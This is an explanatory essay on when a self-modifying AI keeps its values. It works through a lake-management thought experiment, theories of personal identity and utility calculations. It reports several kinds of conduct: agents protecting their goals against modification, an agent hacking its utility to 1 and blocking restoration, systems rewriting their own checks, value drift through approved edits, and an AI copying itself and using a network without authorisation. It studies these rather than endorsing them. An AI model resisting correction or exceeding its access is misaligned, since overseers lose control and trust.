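# What must persist when an AI modifies itself for its values to count as preserved

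## What does it mean to say that a self-modifying AI has kept its values?

A self-modifying AI is one that can change its own later reasoning, goals or architecture. The change may be as small as rewording an instruction or as large as building a replacement, and the resulting system is the successor. AI safety researchers and philosophers of mind both have reason to ask when a successor still has the values of the system it came from. Developers who have studied how one version behaves want to know whether they can rely on the next, and an AI with its own goals faces a similar problem when it decides which changes to make.

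The question already arises in practice. *When LLMs Modify Themselves* (2026) reports experiments in which language models revised themselves over many rounds and kept the words for their core values, but it warns that stable vocabulary does not guarantee aligned behaviour. To judge whether such a model has kept its values, one first has to define what counts as keeping them.

### Agents, goals and world models

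An agent is a system that takes in information about its surroundings and chooses what to do. *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (Everitt, Filan and colleagues, 2016) formally models an agent as a policy, a belief and a utility function. The policy picks an action for every possible history of earlier actions and observations. The belief gives the probability of each next observation, so it serves as a world model, the part of a system that predicts how its surroundings will develop and respond. The utility function gives a numerical score for how well things have gone.

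Suppose an AI manages a lake, and its designers have given it the goal of keeping as many native trout alive there as possible. It runs the aeration pumps, releases hatchery fish and sets the number of fishing permits. Its world model forecasts how oxygen, temperature and predators will affect the fish, and its planner compares courses of action. The world model and planner make up its reasoning machinery, which is distinct from the goal they serve.

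This system's final goal, the thing it pursues for its own sake, is living trout. Oxygen in the water is a subgoal, worth pursuing only because trout need it. *Reflection and Self-Modification Make It All Harder*, an online supplement to the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, gives the everyday example of people who like orange juice for itself but open the car door only to get to the shop that sells it. The difference matters for self-modification because an intelligent agent will routinely change its subgoals as it learns, as Bostrom (2012) observes in *The Superintelligent Will*. A lake AI that stops running its pumps after discovering a better way to keep trout alive has kept its values.

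A utility function makes this precise. It assigns a number, called a utility, to each outcome, and the agent chooses the action with the highest expected utility, which is the sum of each possible outcome's utility multiplied by its probability. Suppose the lake AI's utility is the count of living native trout next spring. Running the pumps all winter gives a 90 per cent chance of 10,000 trout and a 10 per cent chance of 4,000, so the expected count is 9,400. Releasing hatchery fish gives even odds of 14,000 or 3,000, an expected 8,500, so the AI runs the pumps. If it then learns that the hatchery fish are hardier than it thought, and the chance of the good outcome rises to 80 per cent, the expected count from releasing them becomes 11,800. The AI now chooses to release the fish because its beliefs have changed, although its utility function is still the same.

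Doubling every utility and adding 500 would not change any of the AI's choices. Abel and Ho (2026), in *The syntax and semantics of goals*, use a classical result of von Neumann and Morgenstern to make the general point that two utility functions can differ in form and still mean the same thing if they express the same preferences. Squaring the trout count, however, can change what the AI chooses. An AI that maximises the expected square still prefers more trout to fewer, but at the original even odds it would release the hatchery fish, because squaring gives more weight to the chance of 14,000. Two systems can therefore agree on which outcomes are better and still act differently under uncertainty.

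Most agents also care about more than one thing. If the lake AI valued native frogs as well as trout, it would have to weigh them against each other, and a successor that weighed them differently would have different values even if it had the same list of goals. An agent's values are its final goals together with how it trades them off.

### What a self-modifying system can change

An agent that is part of the world it acts on can, in principle, act on itself. Everitt and colleagues count accidents too, such as a Mars rover damaging its own computer by driving into a rock, but the interesting cases are deliberate. The lake AI might retrain its neural network's parameters, the numbers set by training, to read sonar images better. It might replace its planner with one that looks further ahead, or its world model with one that tracks individual fish. It might rewrite its utility function so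 that frogs count too. Or it might design a new system from scratch, give it control of the pumps and shut itself down.

There is a good argument for treating self-modification and building a replacement together, even though they look like different sorts of act. Demski and Garrabrant (2019) point out in *Embedded Agency* that if an agent is made of the same stuff as its environment, its future self is just another part of that environment. They see no deep difference between an agent building a successor that shares its goals and making sure that its own goals stay the same.

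The formal model of Everitt and colleagues captures the main distinction among these changes. Each action in the model both affects the world and selects the policy, or in a variant the utility function, for the next step. An agent that never modifies itself always selects the one it already has. Some policy changes are harmless, such as a rewrite that speeds up computation but leaves behaviour essentially the same. Changing the utility function can defeat the system's purpose. Their example is a chess-playing agent that finds a bug in its text interface and uses it to set its utility to 1 whatever happens. The agent then has no reason to play chess, only a reason to stop anyone from restoring the old function. The AI researcher Steve Omohundro had such dangers in mind when he argued, in *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), that capable systems will try to protect their utility functions.

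Current systems change themselves in more piecemeal ways. *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement in the Era of Large Models* (Pu, Gao and colleagues, 2026) surveys systems that make lasting changes to their model parameters, prompts, memories, tools and workflows. It illustrates how deep these changes can go with a coding agent that keeps submitting untested patches. The agent can add an instruction to its prompt to run the tests first. At a deeper level, it can change the rule that selects its training examples, so that later versions learn from corrected mistakes. Deeper still, it can rewrite the procedure that revises such rules, which changes how all later changes are made.

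Something usually stays fixed while a system modifies itself. Pu and colleagues hold the coding agent's task constant at every depth. The system in *Darwin Gödel Machine* (2025) rewrites its own code and keeps an archive of the resulting agents, but it cannot rewrite the process that explores the archive and picks parents for the next round. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) describes another coding agent, Live-SWE-Agent, which alters its own tools while working on a software problem. In cases like these, an outsider can still identify a goal that the designers wrote down outside the parts that the system changes.

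### Why "the same goal" is hard to pin down

When a system keeps its utility function on a separate line of code, "same goal" has the obvious meaning that this line is the same before and after the modification, however much the planner and world model change.

A neural network has no such line unless someone gives it one. Omohundro expected the first capable systems to have their goals buried in an algorithm, and reasoned that a system able to foresee its own future changes would want to make those goals explicit before going any further. Until it does, there may be nothing to compare before and after a change. Imagine that the lake AI's concern for trout consists of thousands of learned tendencies, which govern the sensor readings it attends to, the forecasts it computes and the plans it discards early. Many of those tendencies belong to the planner. If the AI now installs a planner that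 works on other principles, it loses those tendencies, and the new planner has no parts that correspond to them one by one. Looking for matching parts is then probably the wrong way to tell whether the AI has kept its goal.

The supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* argues that human minds do not keep final and instrumental values separate. It gives the example of someone who drives to the shop only for groceries but may, after a hundred trips, grow fond of the drive. An AI whose values grew up in training could have the two kinds similarly mixed, in which case even a perfect record of its parameters would have no label marking the part to preserve.

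A line stating a goal does not by itself show that an AI has that goal, since there may be no process that reads the line. Bostrom suggests that for an agent to "have" a set of motivations, they may need to be functionally integrated with its decision-making. Psychologists test for this in rats by moving the water in a maze. If a rat soon stops heading for the old spot, they take its behaviour to be goal-directed; if it keeps going there, they attribute the behaviour to habit. Abel and Ho treat this capacity to combine a goal with new knowledge as perhaps the hallmark of goal-directed behaviour. A goal can also outlast the line that states it. In *Goals That Grow Back*, the AI researcher Ben Goertzel says that a system possesses a goal, and has not merely adopted it, if its own processes would regenerate the goal after someone deleted the explicit text, restoring its real control over behaviour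 and not just the words.

The line's meaning also depends on the world model. Every world model has an ontology, the set of objects and states it uses to describe the world, and the word "trout" refers to something only if the ontology includes trout. If the lake AI switched to a model that tracks biomass flows and gene frequencies, the line could stay exactly the same but no longer refer to anything. Bostrom notes that an agent in this position might rewrite its goal in the new terms, changing the text to preserve the goal.

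A system's behaviour alone does not determine its goal, which is a reason for caution about using behaviour to judge whether it has kept its values. Everitt and colleagues note that in the standard setting, where agents cannot modify themselves, any policy is optimal for some utility function, namely one that gives the highest score for doing whatever that policy does. An observer must therefore also assume something about which goals are plausible, or about how competent the system is, before treating its behaviour as evidence of its goal.

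Self-modification raises a further difficulty. Perrier (2026) notes in *Deconstructing Superintelligence* that, for ordinary software, outside arrangements such as version control and institutional records establish that today's program continues yesterday's. A system that modifies itself without limit can change its own evaluators, its model of itself and the tests it would use to recognise a later version as its continuation. If an AI can rewrite its test for "same values", it can pass that test even when its values have changed. Some standard therefore has to come from outside the modification, and the rest of the discussion considers the candidates.

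### Two senses of "same", and three criteria

Philosophers distinguish two senses of "same." Numerical sameness holds only between a thing and itself. Qualitative sameness means sharing properties, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Identity* notes that it comes in degrees: a poodle and a Great Dane share some properties because both are dogs, and two poodles very likely share more. Even two things that are exactly alike are still numerically distinct. A thing can also change in quality and remain numerically the same, like a pan that was cold and is now hot, an example from the encyclopedia's *Identity Over Time*.

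Talk of an AI "keeping" its values draws on both senses. "Keep" suggests one thing that continues through a change, like the pan. But the owners of the lake would want to check whether the new system's values resemble the old one's, and two unrelated machines could also have similar values. The three criteria differ partly in how much weight they give each sense.

Under the functionalist criterion, values are preserved if the successor is disposed to choose in line with the old values, given its beliefs and abilities. Under the content criterion, they are preserved if the successor's goal representations are about the same things as the original's and rank them the same way. Under the causal-lineage criterion, they are preserved only if the original's values produced the successor's through the right kind of process.

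The functionalist criterion includes a proviso about belief because a false belief can make an agent fail at a goal it still has. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) studies agents navigating a grid, and notes that an agent may miss its target while acting sensibly on a mistaken picture of the grid. Likewise, a lake AI with a faulty oxygen sensor could kill trout even though it still cares about them.

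The causal lineage criterion has a model in theories of what makes someone the same person over time, the best known of which is Derek Parfit's. *Against Coercion* (2026) summarises the mainstream psychological view as holding that a person persists through the continuity of psychological characteristics and a proper causal mechanism that supports it. The causal lineage criterion sets a necessary condition on the history of an AI's values, whereas the other two criteria set sufficient conditions for preservation. A defender of causal lineage can therefore also require sameness of content or behaviour.

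### Four successors of the lake AI

Suppose the original lake AI stores its goal as a sentence in a file, and its planner reads the sentence whenever it scores a plan. Here are four systems that might be running the lake some years later.

Successor A still stores the old sentence word for word, but no part of A uses it. A new planner scores plans by some other measure, so if an engineer changed "trout" to "carp" in the file, A would behave exactly as before.

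Successor B has no goal text. When the original redesigned itself, it replaced the file and the planner with a single network that turns sensor readings into actions. B's memory contains no sentence about trout, but B still always makes the choice required by the old goal.

Successor C is built by a team that has no connection to the lake AI and has never seen its code. C has the same goal as the lake AI and behaves in the same way, and it takes over the pumps when the original shuts down.

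Fifty small edits produce Successor D, and the version running at the time examines and approves each one. An early edit counts only trout above a certain length, because the sonar misses the small ones. A later edit gives extra weight to fish that anglers will pay to catch, since permits fund the hatchery. Another, later still, adds permit income directly to the score. After the fiftieth edit, the system maximises fishing revenue.

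In a routine upgrade, an AI keeps its stored goal, its conduct and its line of descent, so nobody has to ask which of them preserves its values. The lake cases separate these criteria. A keeps the text of the goal but behaves differently. B behaves as the original did but no longer has that text. C has both the text and the conduct but does not descend from the original. D descends from the original through an unbroken chain of approvals but pursues a different goal.

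## Is keeping the same values the same as remaining the same agent?

A system that can copy, merge and rewrite itself may remain the same agent while its values change, and its values may carry on in a different agent. The owners of the lake might ask whether the system now running the pumps is still their AI, but they can't safely infer from a yes that it still cares about trout. With people, that inference usually works because a person's values nearly always stay much the same from one week to the next.

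On the psychological theory of personal identity, character and desires are part of what connects one stage of a mind to another.

### Connectedness and continuity

*Personal Identity* (Parfit, 1971) distinguishes psychological connectedness from psychological continuity. Connectedness consists of direct links between a mind at one time and a mind at another, such as those between a memory and the experience it came from, an intention and the act that carries it out, or different expressions of a lasting trait. Two stages of a mind may have many of these links or few, so connectedness comes in degrees. Continuity needs only an overlapping chain of links, so it can join two stages that have no direct links to each other.

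Continuity is transitive. If a first stage is continuous with a second, and the second with a third, then the first is continuous with the third, because the two chains join to make one longer chain. Connectedness, however, is not transitive. A woman of eighty may remember most of her life at fifty, and at fifty she may have remembered most of her life at twenty, but at eighty she may remember little about being twenty.

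Parfit uses the idea of a quasi-memory to avoid assuming that all these stages belong to one person. A quasi-memory is an apparent memory that depends on a past experience in the usual way but leaves open whose experience it was. This lets him describe imaginary beings that reproduce by splitting in two and pass on their memories and intentions. The founder of such a line is as close to its immediate offspring as a person today is to the same person tomorrow. After many splits, the founder's memories have faded and other ambitions have replaced its own, so it is as distant from its descendants as a man is from his great-great-grandson. A remote descendant could call the founder an "ancestral self", but not a past self. Parfit also imagines beings that never split or die but whose memories and characters are slowly replaced, and he thinks that they too should speak of successive selves instead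 of one endless life. An AI that edits itself for years could be in much the same position.

### How much is left after fifty changes

In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), Parfit defines psychological continuity as an overlapping chain of strong connectedness. Two stages of a person are strongly connected if they share at least half as many direct psychological links as nearly every actual person has from one day to the next.

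The same test can be applied to values alone. Successor D came from fifty small edits. Suppose that each edit keeps 95 per cent of the previous version's values, and that any original value still present has a 95 per cent chance of surviving the next edit, whatever happened earlier. Each version is then strongly connected to the next, so D is continuous with the original, but the expected share of the original values left in D is only 0.95 to the power of 50, or about 8 per cent. The expected share drops below half at the fourteenth edit.

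An engineer who compared each version only with the previous one would find 95 per cent agreement every time. But each edit would have to preserve about 99.9 per cent of the values for 95 per cent of the original ones to remain after fifty edits.

These figures depend heavily on the assumption of independence. If every edit replaced the same peripheral 5 per cent of values, the other 95 per cent would survive all fifty edits, but none of the original values would be left after twenty edits if each removed a different 5 per cent. High agreement from step to step is compatible with keeping nearly everything or nothing, so only a comparison with the original can show how much was kept. Counting values is also crude because it ignores the trade-offs between them. D could keep every value on the original's list and still end up maximising revenue if the weight on permit income grew large enough.

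Strong connectedness in the full sense does not guarantee shared values either, because its links include memories and intentions as well as character. D may have a complete record of every winter on the lake and all the skills of its predecessors, so it might be strongly connected to the original and have almost none of its values.

### Surviving a change of values

People change their values without ceasing to exist. Moore and Gottlieb's lecture notes on Parfit, *Can you be selfish without a self?*, give the example of a lecturer who converts to Catholicism before Thursday's class. The person who turns up on Thursday is numerically the same but qualitatively different. A convert may start giving her money to causes she used to oppose, but it is still her money, and she still owes her old debts.

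In fusion, two people grow together into one person who has the quasi-memories of both. In Parfit's example, one of them hates red hair and always votes Labour, while the other loves red hair and always votes Conservative. If the opposed desires are equally strong, they cancel out, and the resulting person is indifferent to red hair and is a floating voter. Parfit thinks this is neither clearly survival nor clearly a failure to survive, though he remarks that only the very self-satisfied would regard losing some of their desires as death. If the lake AI merged with a system that wanted the trout gone, the result could be an agent that remembered both histories in full but did not care about trout.

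Many people would nevertheless resist the idea that someone can lose their deepest values and still be the same person. *The Essential Moral Self* (Strohminger and Nichols, 2014) tested this in five experiments. In one, participants read about a man who receives a partial brain transplant after an accident. Depending on the version, he wakes up with his mind unchanged, or without his ability to recognise objects, his memories, his desires or his moral conscience. Participants rated whether he was still the same person, and the loss of conscience lowered their ratings most. Other experiments asked how much a pill would change someone if it altered a single trait, how changes in a friend not seen for forty years would affect that friend's identity, and which traits would follow a soul into a new body. Across the experiments, participants treated moral traits as the most essential part of identity.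 Memory also mattered, especially emotional and autobiographical memory, while perception and basic cognition mattered about as little as physical features.

The experiments are good evidence about how people use the words "same person", and so about how users might react if an AI's character changed. They are weaker evidence about what it takes to persist. Parfit points out that someone who says a man is "no longer the same person" after an accident usually means that the same man now has a different character, which is a claim about both kinds of sameness. Some participants may have meant this too. The findings also concern moral traits in humans, and participants treated ordinary desires as less important to identity. A concern for the number of trout in a lake may be closer to an ordinary desire than to a moral trait.

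Philosophers can defend a similar view without surveys. *Against Coercion* proposes that a digital agent has a "Personality Frame" made up of its basic reasoning capacities, stable preferences and higher-order goals. It argues that an agent can rewrite its own processing rules and remain a unified, free agent as long as the changes fit this frame. If that is right, a system that abandons its core values does not survive as the same agent. But keeping those values would be necessary for remaining the same agent, not sufficient, since another agent could have the same ones.

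Users already recognise an AI's character without deciding which entity it belongs to. *This Is So Claude!* (2026) argues that people who make remarks such as "this sounds like Claude" are not claiming to have found the level of technical description that defines where the entity they are talking to begins and ends. They can recognise the character whether or not they are dealing with the same entity as yesterday.

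### Values that outlive their holder

Parfit imagines a scanner that records the state of every cell in a traveller's body and sends the data to Mars, where a machine builds an exact replica. The scanner leaves the traveller alive on Earth, but with heart damage that will kill him within days. He talks to the replica by video link. The replica loves the traveller's wife, has all his drafts and intentions, and will finish the book he is writing. They are plainly two people, because the replica feels nothing when the traveller pinches himself.

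The story supports the controversial claim that being destroyed and replicated is about as good as ordinary survival. One can reject that claim and still accept that the traveller's aims will outlive him, because someone who wants the same things will carry on his work.

Copying makes the difference between identity and values easier to see. Suppose the lake AI copies itself onto two machines, East and West, and then deletes itself. At most one of the copies can be the original. If both were, East and West would be a single thing, but an engineer can switch off one and leave the other running. Both can still have the original's values, just as two copies of a novel can have the same plot.

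Parfit uses a human version of this case, borrowed from the philosopher David Wiggins, to argue that identity is not what matters in survival. A surgeon transplants each half of a man's brain into a new body, and both people who wake up have his character and seem to remember his life. If the surgeon had transplanted only one half and destroyed the other, the man would presumably have survived, since people have survived with half their brains destroyed. Parfit sees no reason why a second successful transplant should change that, and asks, "How could a double success be a failure?" The man can't be only one of the two people, because neither has a better claim to be him. Saying that he is both, in the strict sense of identity, would mean counting two people who might live at opposite ends of the earth as together making up one person. Parfit concludes that the man's relation to each of them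 contains everything that matters in ordinary survival, although it is not identity. In his view, people speak of identity when that relation holds between one person and just one other, and should stop when it branches.

He later called the relation that matters Relation R, which is connectedness and continuity with the right kind of cause. His argument concerns what a person should care about when looking ahead to his own future, and the owners of a lake have other concerns. They can still separate the important question from the question of identity, as he does, without accepting his answer. A successor might stand in Relation R to the lake AI mainly through its memories, which would not protect the trout.

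*Never forget where you came from*, by Moore and Gottlieb, asks why a theory of rational concern should have to cover science-fiction cases such as teletransporters if personal identity is a biological reality that holds up across realistic life events. This objection has some force for human beings, whom nobody can copy, but very little for software. Moore and Gottlieb's notes on selfishness mention Anthropic's advice to programmers to have one instance of Claude write code and another review it. The two instances run on the same model and differ only in the text in their context windows.

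### Does the closest continuer keep the values?

In *Philosophical Explanations* (1981), Robert Nozick proposed a theory of identity meant to handle duplication. Under this theory, a later thing is the same as an earlier one if it grew out of the earlier one, resembles it closely enough, and is closer to it than any rival is. If two candidates are equally close, neither is the same thing as the original.

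East and West tie, so on this theory the lake AI has ceased to exist. If an engineer had deleted West before it started, East would have been the lake AI. Yet East has the same code, goal and dispositions in both cases. What happens to West on another machine can therefore change whether East is the original without changing whether East has the original's values. The same is true of uneven copies. If East keeps 95 per cent of the original's values, West keeps 80 per cent, and they are otherwise alike, East is the closest continuer. If East had never existed, West could have been the continuer with the same 80 per cent.

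Nozick accepted that identity can depend on rivals in this way, and gave a persuasive example. The Vienna Circle was a group of philosophers whom the Nazis drove into exile. Suppose it had twenty members, and three of them keep meeting in Istanbul and hear that all the others have died. They may reasonably consider themselves the Vienna Circle. Then they learn that nine other members have been meeting in America all along, so the Vienna Circle was the group in America.

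That seems right about clubs, and the rule may suit any question that allows only one successor, such as who takes over a contract or a bank account. It is a poor guide to whether values are preserved, because any number of successors can hold the same values. Parfit discusses Bernard Williams's principle that the grounds for asserting an important judgement should differ importantly from the grounds for denying it. For owners who care about trout, West's existence makes no important difference to whether they can safely leave East in charge.

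### Counting agents by what they pursue

One could instead include values in the definition of an agent. Bostrom imagines advanced software agents that swap memories, download skills and rewrite their personalities, so a population of them resembles a "functional soup" more than a society of lasting individuals. He suggests that for some purposes it might be better to divide such a soup into "teleological threads", distinguished by their final values rather than by their bodies, memories, personalities or abilities. Continuity of goals might then be a key aspect of survival.

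An observer who treated East and West as one thread would predict their behaviour better than one who expected two rivals. They want the same thing, so they have reason to cooperate, and neither has much reason to resist deletion if the other can do all the work.

Individuating threads by their final values is circular, though, as an account of what it takes to keep one's values. If a thread is defined by its final values, it cannot change them. A system that adopts new final values ends one thread and begins another, and nobody can tell whether this has happened without already knowing what counts as the same values. Gradual change is also hard to handle, because none of D's fifty edits is an obvious place for the thread to break. And if only values matter, Successor C belongs to the same thread as the lake AI, although the two systems have never had contact. One could also require a connected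 history, but that would bring back the question of lineage that individuation by values seemed to avoid.

Lawyers have a practical reason to count agents by their goals. Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026), in *How to Count AIs*, imagine a household AI that makes seventeen copies of itself to improve a slow internet connection, consults several other companies' models, and ends up using a defence contractor's network without authorisation. To hold anyone responsible, a court would need what Arbel and colleagues call thin identity, which ties each action to a human. But they argue that the law will also need to deter AI agents directly, which requires thick identity, a way of sorting AI systems into lasting units with coherent goals.

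They illustrate it with identical twins, Anna and Betty. Whenever either does wrong, Anna gets the blame. If Betty does not care about Anna, punishing Anna will never deter Betty, so the law has to treat them as two agents. But if both are happy as long as either gets what she wants, Anna will gladly confess to Betty's crimes, and the law has to treat them as a single agent and punish both. Arbel and colleagues apply the same reasoning to shutdown. Ending one conversation may shut down something its goals depend on if each conversation has its own goals, but not if every instance of the model shares the same goals.

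If an agent is identified only by its goals, it could commit fraud and then rewrite its goals, and the culprit would no longer exist. Arbel and colleagues propose a remedy that should largely solve this problem. AIs would act through an "A-corp", a company that humans own and AIs run, with property in its own name. The AIs in charge would have a strong incentive to share control only with AIs that shared their goals, because others might squander the company's resources. If the managers' goals changed, a court could still collect a debt from the company, because its legal record would establish who owed the money. Whom the penalty could deter would still depend on the managers' goals.

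### Conversations, models and personas

With language models, it is hard even to say which thing is supposed to persist. Chalmers, in *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, argues that users are talking to virtual entities that belong to particular threads of conversation, not to an abstract model or a piece of hardware. Beckmann and Butlin (2026), in *Where is the Mind?*, explain why the model and the hardware are poor candidates. A model is a mathematical function that stays the same throughout a conversation but produces very different behaviour in different ones. As for hardware, one conversation may pass through servers in New York, Texas and California, and one chip may serve many conversations at once. Chalmers prefers the thread to the virtual instance, which is the model as it runs in a single conversation. A thread can continue even if the provider switches models halfway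 through, because the new model takes over the conversation so far.

On this view, identity and values can vary independently in ordinary use. If the new model has different values, the same thread continues with different values. If a provider runs a million conversations on one model, there are a million threads that may all have the same values.

The philosopher Jonathan Birch objects that nothing persists even within a conversation, because only the transcript and the similarity of the model's weights connect one step to the next. Beckmann and Butlin reply that much more passes between steps. A language model processes text in small units called tokens, and at each new token its attention mechanism draws on stored internal signals from the earlier ones. In Llama 3 70B, a mid-sized model, the prediction at token 101 draws on 64,000 of these signals (8 attention heads in each of 80 layers,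 for 100 earlier positions), each made up of 128 numbers. Beckmann and Butlin take this as a reason to prefer the virtual instance to the thread.

Beckmann and Butlin's evidence supports connectedness within a conversation, but it does not show that values stay the same, since the same streams would still carry information if a prompt turned the model into a character with other goals. They acknowledge that prompts can change behaviour radically, and they argue for taking seriously two further views, which tie a mind to a persona either within one conversation or across a whole model. On either view, a large enough change of character would replace one mind with another.

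An agent's description of itself is a poor guide to whether it has kept the same values or remained the same agent. *Time, Identity and Consciousness in Language Model Agents* (2026) distinguishes between an agent's implementation (such as its memory slots and tool permissions), the goals and plans that constrain its behaviour, and what it says about itself. A system could keep introducing itself as "FinanceBot" after its goals had changed completely.

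### Identity by degrees

Hendrycks (2026), in *Eigenism*, drops the demand for a yes or no. An eigenist agent evaluates an outcome by adding up the wellbeing of everyone in it, after multiplying each individual's wellbeing by that individual's connectedness to the agent:

S = Σ c × w

Here w is an individual's wellbeing and c, between 0 and 1, is the fraction of the agent's identity pattern that the individual carries. The pattern includes memories, skills, relationships and traits. If the pattern consists of independent pieces of information, a system gets credit for each piece it carries, divided by the number of active systems that carry that piece. The system's connectedness is the sum of these credits divided by the total information in the pattern.

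Under the formula, if an AI makes a thousand instances of itself and 999 shut down while all are still identical, almost nothing is lost, just as shredding 999 of the last thousand copies of *Hamlet* would leave the play intact. But once the instances have had different experiences, deleting one destroys something unique.

Connectedness works less well as a measure of whether values survive. Suppose the lake AI's pattern contains 100 bits of information, 90 of them private memories of the lake and 10 of them its values. A successor that keeps all the memories but no longer cares about trout has a connectedness of 0.9. A successor that keeps the values but none of the memories has a connectedness of 0.1. If nine other systems share those values, this falls to 0.01, one ninetieth of the score of the successor that lost them. Hendrycks intends the discount for shared information, since common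 traits do little to distinguish one agent from another. But he also says that an upgrade that completely overwrites a system's character amounts to destroying the system and then replacing it. The formula will not always give that result, because a character may take up little information or be widely shared.

Identity does matter when a value refers to the agent that holds it, as in eigenism. Hendrycks predicts that highly capable artificial minds will come to care about wellbeing in proportion to its connection with themselves. If an AI that wants its own pattern to flourish makes two copies, both may describe their goal in the same words. But as their histories diverge, those words come to refer to different things, and the copies may compete. Whether either has kept the original goal depends on whom that goal was about. The lake AI's goal is only about trout, so East and West can both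 pursue it without settling which of them, if either, is the original.

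## Does an agent need a successor that shares its values, or only one that serves them?

Suppose the lake AI can install one of two replacements. One has the same goal as the original, as many living native trout as possible, and would keep about 8,000 alive each year. The other's only goal is clear water, but because it plans better and clear water suits trout, it would keep about 9,000 alive. Only the first successor shares the original's values, but the second serves them better because it keeps more trout alive.

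According to the best-known argument about goals and self-modification, a capable agent will try to keep its final goals unchanged. The argument supports wanting a successor that serves those goals, which is a weaker requirement than wanting one that shares them.

### Why an agent would protect its goals

Omohundro (2008), in *The basic AI drives*, argues that almost all capable systems will protect their utility functions from modification. An agent considering a change to its goal has to compare the future with the change to the future without it, and it judges both by the goal it still has. Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström (2020), in *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function*, imagine a paperclip maker that considers switching to thumbtacks. It asks which goal would lead to more paperclips, and the answer is usually the old one. *Rational agents have universal drives* (Self-Aware Systems,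 2013) gives the example of a chess robot that resists being made to play checkers as well, because it would then play less chess.

Bostrom calls this motive goal-content integrity. An agent that keeps its present final goals is more likely to work for them later, so it has a reason now to prevent changes to them. He considers this motive more fundamental, in a sense, than survival, at least for software that can switch bodies or copy itself exactly.

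In this argument, keeping the goal matters as a means, because an agent that wants trout tends to produce trout. The philosopher Sharadin points out in *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence* that arguments like Bostrom's need an account of what it is to "promote" a goal. If promoting a goal means making its achievement more likely, or achieving more of it, the lake AI promotes its goal best by installing the clear-water successor.

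It might still hesitate, because the clearest water may not contain living trout. Suppose that in any year there is some chance that the clearest water will come from a treatment that kills every fish. Only the clear-water successor would use it. If the chance is 5 per cent, that successor still delivers 8,550 trout on average in the first year. If the chance is above one in nine, the successor that shares the goal delivers more on average. Over many years the risk matters more, since dead trout leave no young.

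A shared goal therefore keeps a successor useful in situations that the original agent did not foresee, which is probably why sharing an agent's values is usually the best way to serve them. But giving a successor the same goal can also have drawbacks, and an agent that cares only about trout has no reason to accept them if they harm trout more than the shared goal helps.

### When changing a goal serves it

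Both Omohundro and Bostrom allow for exceptions. Bostrom gives four reasons an agent may deliberately change its own final goals: commitments to others, other agents' preferences, its preferences about its own goals, and the resources needed to store them.

Commitments matter because an agent may miss out on good deals if its partners can't trust it. Miller and colleagues illustrate the problem with a game in which an AI wants Alice to play "Nice" and promises her a reward if she does. Once she has played Nice, the AI gains nothing by giving her the reward. Alice foresees this and plays "Mean", so both lose. If the AI could visibly rewrite its utility function to give breaking its word a very low value, Alice would trust the promise and the AI would do better by its old function. Miller and colleagues also quote Omohundro's version, in which an agent adds a taste for revenge, even at a loss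 to itself, to deter attackers.

Miller and colleagues argue that the best behaviour available to such an agent includes changing its goal, not just acting as the new goal would direct, because other agents respond to the utility function itself, as far as they can observe it. An agent that could fake the change would do better still, but its partners know this and will look for evidence that is hard to fake.

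Other agents may also care directly about what an agent wants. Self-Aware Systems suggests that a very poor system might accept payment to adopt a marketer's goals, and that a defeated military system would rather be modified in a way that kept some of its original goals than be destroyed. An agent may also have preferences about its own goals, such as wanting to be motivated by compassion. And if storing part of a utility function takes more resources than that part is ever likely to be worth, the agent has reason to delete it. For example, the lake AI might delete a long clause about a species of sturgeon that died out centuries ago.

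Miller and colleagues state that a rational AI should change its utility function if and only if it expects the change to make it better off by the standard of its current one. In one of their examples, a paperclip maximiser expects to meet enemies, so it publicly changes itself so that green paperclips cause it enormous harm. Its enemies then make green paperclips to hurt it, which increases the total number of paperclips. The new system hates green paperclips, which the old one wanted, yet it serves the old goal better than an exact copy would.

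But the rule applies to one change at a time, so a series of changes can take an agent far from its original values. In another of their stories, a paperclip maximiser allies with a thumbtack maximiser, and to create trust each adopts a utility function that weights the two products equally. They then meet a powerful third AI that loves thumbtacks, detests paperclips and threatens war unless they adopt its values. They agree because, under their mixed function, the extra thumbtacks outweigh the loss of every paperclip. The former paperclip maximiser approved both changes and ended up with a goal opposed to its first one. It could have protected itself by adding a clause to the first change that forbade any later change that was worse by its original function, but such a clause would have given its partner less reason to trust it.

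How often these exceptions apply depends on how powerful the other agents around it are. Miller and colleagues argue that an AI far more powerful than everything around it has little reason to change its goals to please others. If it had a few strong rivals, it would probably make some changes. In very fierce competition, under certain plausible conditions, it would replace almost its entire original utility function with one that helped it survive.

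### Three ways to value the future

The informal argument assumes that an agent judges a change by its current goal and foresees what the change will lead it to do. Everitt and colleagues show what happens when either assumption fails. In their model, each action also selects the policy or utility function for the next step. An agent values a plan by adding up the scores it expects at each future step, with the score *n* steps ahead multiplied by γⁿ. The discount factor γ is between 0 and 1, so later scores count for less.

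They define three kinds of agent:

- A hedonistic agent scores each future step with the utility function that the action at that step selects. If it plans to change its function, it uses the new one.
- An ignorant agent scores every step with its current utility function, and predicts the future as if its present policy will go on making the choices, whatever it has installed.
- A realistic agent also scores every step with its current utility function, but it predicts that each choice will come from the policy in place at the time.

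Suppose an AI manages a lake, and its utility each year is the number of trout divided by 10,000, capped at 1. If it runs the pumps every winter, the lake holds 8,000 trout and it scores 0.8 a year. Now suppose it can replace its utility function with the instruction "always return 1". Running the pumps this winter is its best action on the lake whether or not it makes the replacement. From next winter, however, a successor that scores everything at 1 would have no reason to run them. If the successor left them off and the lake then held 2,000 trout, the score by the original function would be 0.2 a year.

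With γ at 0.9, a constant yearly score of *c* adds up to *c*/(1 − 0.9), or 10*c*. Keeping the goal is therefore worth 0.8 × 10 = 8 to all three agents, but they disagree about installing the new function.

| Agent | Function it scores with | Policy it expects to act | Keep the goal | Install "always return 1" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | The one selected at each step | Its present one | 8 | 10 |
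| Ignorant | Its current one | Its present one | 8 | 8 |
| Realistic | Its current one | The one in place at each step | 8 | 2.6 |

The hedonistic agent expects a score of 1 every year, for a total of 10, so it makes the change. The ignorant agent expects its present policy to keep the pumps running, so it sees no difference and may make the change or not. The realistic agent expects 0.8 this winter and 0.2 in each later one, for a total of 0.8 + 9 × 0.2 = 2.6, so it refuses.

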